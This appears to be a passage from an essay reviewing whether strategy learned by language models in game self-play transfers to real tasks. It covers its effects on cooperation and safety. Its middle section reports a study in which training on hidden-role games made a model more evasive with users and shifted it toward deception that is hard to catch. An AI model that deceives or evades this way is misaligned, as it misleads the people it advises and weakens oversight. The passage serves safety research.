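Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Sutton write that agents of that kind "did not leap the gap" from simulation (closed problems with a single, precise reward) to reality (open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined). They propose that agents act in the world over months or years and learn from the consequences. Their argument supports learning by interaction, but not the claim that skill at games carries over to other tasks. If their plan worked, developers could train strategy on real results and wouldn't need games as a substitute.

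Schaul (2024) comes closer to defending the indirect route in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. He asks how far a system could improve by producing and judging its own text, with no new information from outside. Besides enough computing power, the system would need feedback that stays in line with what an outside observer wants, and experience that covers everything the observer cares about. Schaul proposes to supply both with language games. He defines a language game as a set of rules that a program can run for exchanging text, with a score for each player at the end. Debate and negotiation can take this form.

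Schaul argues in his section headings that language games are "all you need", provided "you have enough of them" and "play the right ones". He wants many games because a reliable score is possible for a narrow game but hard to design for language as a whole.

Schaul's conditions require training to cover everything that matters. Poker and tic-tac-toe don't cover contract negotiation, so the conditions give no reason to expect these games to teach it. Among thousands of language games, however, a few would probably resemble any given negotiation, and the skill would only have to transfer between similar tasks. The evidence for that kind of transfer is much better. Hua and colleagues found transfer between negotiations with a similar structure, and DeepMind's XLand agents handled new tasks after training on a very large and varied set. Schaul also suggests that a system could write new games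 for itself. *GameSmith* (2026) uses synthesised games for zero-sum self-play, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

A person or system still has to pick the right games. Schaul suggests a "meta-critic" that judges only which games do more good than harm, and can do so after the system has played them. That is much easier than judging every answer. But if the purpose is better strategy in the real world, the meta-critic must be able to identify it, which is the ability that was missing in the first place. Schaul concedes that a system that both invented and chose its own games would lack well-defined feedback. He et al.'s tests on unfamiliar games served a similar purpose on a small scale, but they were easy to run only because the target was another game.

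Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, doubted from the start that games would lead to general ability. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the field's years of reinforcement learning on games "a bit of a misstep". He had wanted something that could do the work of an accountant, and "just didn't see how games add up to it".

Karpathy's own project at OpenAI, an agent that used web pages through a keyboard and mouse, also came too early. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, and he concludes that researchers needed language models first. Game training now starts from a language model, which addresses this part of his criticism but not the part about accountants. Software repair is probably the closest test to office work so far, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no clear gain in it from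 training on a hundred games.

Karpathy called self-play "extremely powerful" and imagined one language model setting ever harder problems for another, but said that no one had yet done this. Small experiments along these lines had already appeared, including Liu and colleagues' first paper, though none shows the kind of improvement he had in mind.

Another reason for doubt comes from a study by Sarangi and Salam (2026), cited by He and colleagues, which trained small models on problems about what another person believes. The models got better at familiar problems, but the improvement didn't carry over when the structure of the task changed. One type of problem may have offered too little variety, just as CoinRun agents failed on new levels until they had practised on thousands. More varied games might therefore produce wider transfer, but nobody has yet confirmed this for strategy outside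 games.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) raises a narrower objection. It argues that a method for deceiving opponents in hidden-role games can't work without separate observable actions, a stable group of players with identifiable roles, and opponents who reason about the probability of each role. This is convincing for a method built around those features, but a language model deceives by writing sentences, which it can do in any setting.

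### Lying after training to win

He and colleagues tested whether training on hidden-role games changed their model's honesty outside the games. They used AI-LieDar, a test in which a model acts as an assistant with a reason to hide something unfavourable. The untrained model told outright lies in 62 per cent of conversations. That share fell to 47 per cent after the model learned to imitate winning play, and then to 31 per cent after 240 updates of reinforcement learning. But during reinforcement learning, partial lies, in which the model concealed or dodged the truth, rose from 27 to 45 per cent. The share of truthful answers didn't change significantly, so the model had become more evasive but no more honest.

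The model's lies in the games changed in a similar way. Over the same 240 updates, false statements that contradicted information available to it fell from 13 to 7 per cent of its speeches in hidden roles, and accusations against players whom that information showed to be innocent rose from 22 to 40 per cent. A suspicion is harder for other players to disprove than a false claim about an earlier vote, which they can check. Rewarding wins seems to have favoured deception that is hard to catch, and the same pattern then appeared in ordinary conversation.

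This is the most direct evidence that a habit learned in deceptive games can spread beyond them, but it comes from one run. There was no control model trained for as long on a harmless task, so other reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect. The fall from 62 to 47 per cent may have little to do with games, because the model was imitating GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma at that stage and could have picked up their general style.

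The training also included a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model, which may have limited how much the model changed. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper on misalignment among models that compete for audiences, cites work in which such penalties reduced misalignment but made models perform worse. It also cites evidence that training on narrow sets of unsafe examples can make a model deceptive in unrelated areas.

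*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* places some game-playing agents in its lowest category of risk, partly because everything resets when a game ends. That is a good reason for an agent that only plays games, but a language model keeps the changes to its parameters and may next be used for something else, such as advising someone on buying a used car.

The model's skill at deception transferred less than its preference for evasion, since it became no better at hiding from an unfamiliar opponent. Its skill at detection did transfer, and its win rate against the same opponent rose from 40.8 to 57.2 per cent when it played the side that has to find the hidden players. If other studies found the same, hidden-role games might help defenders more than deceivers. However, He and colleagues suggest that training against more varied opponents could teach deception that transfers.

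### Cooperating after training to compete

Training on competitive games could also make a model less willing to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that cooperation offers no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose two traders gain 3 each if both deal fairly and 1 each if both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gets nothing. A reward based only on who does better counts 5–0 as a win and treats 3–3 and 1–1 as the same draw. Liu and colleagues score their trading game this way, even though a trade could leave both players better off.

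*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trains models on games in which both players can gain, and looks for strategies that encourage cooperation without inviting exploitation. Cooperative skill can carry over between games, since the model trained on Hanabi also improved at a group number-guessing game. But the self-play studies on poker and tic-tac-toe didn't measure whether their models became less cooperative elsewhere.

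Comparing finished models can't show whether training on games caused the differences between them. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games. The models competed in similar ways, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent for Google's.

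Cooperation is also hard to measure. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the larger models tested cooperated at or near 100 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when the options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers renamed them "Circle" and "Square", the models' choices became mixed and erratic. A test of cooperation before and after game training should therefore use neutral names for the options, or it may measure only how the model reacts to a familiar word.

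### How much time the scoring problem buys

An agent that learns from the physical world has to wait for results. Silver and Sutton give the example of a new drug, whose trials can't be completed overnight, and suggest that this delay may act as a "natural brake" on AI systems improving themselves. Models would also be slower to learn strategy if they could learn it only from real negotiations, elections and markets. Researchers would then have longer to develop safeguards before models became very good at strategy.

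If skill at games carried over, slow learning would no longer limit a model's strategic ability. Liu and colleagues' game training took about a day. The change could be easy to miss, because a developer who trains a model on party games may see no reason to test it for manipulation in business or politics, so developers would have to test for strategic competence after any large amount of game training. Schaul's scheme would help a little, since the designers could see which games a system was playing and how quickly it was learning each one, and could intervene.

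If skill at games didn't carry over, the delay would remain but be shorter than you would expect from the scoring problem alone. Developers can train models directly on simulated negotiations, as Hua and colleagues did. They can have another language model judge strategic behaviour, although He and colleagues note that such judges are expensive, noisy and open to exploitation. They can also reward quick signals such as weekly sales instead of slow ones such as a company's survival. A model trained on weekly sales might learn poor long-term strategy but still become very good at persuading customers.

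Slow learning from real results would also carry risks, because the agent would be practising on real people. Silver and Sutton warn that agents autonomously pursuing long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene. A model that learns from games makes its early mistakes where they do no harm, but its developers know little about how it will act when its mistakes could cause harm.
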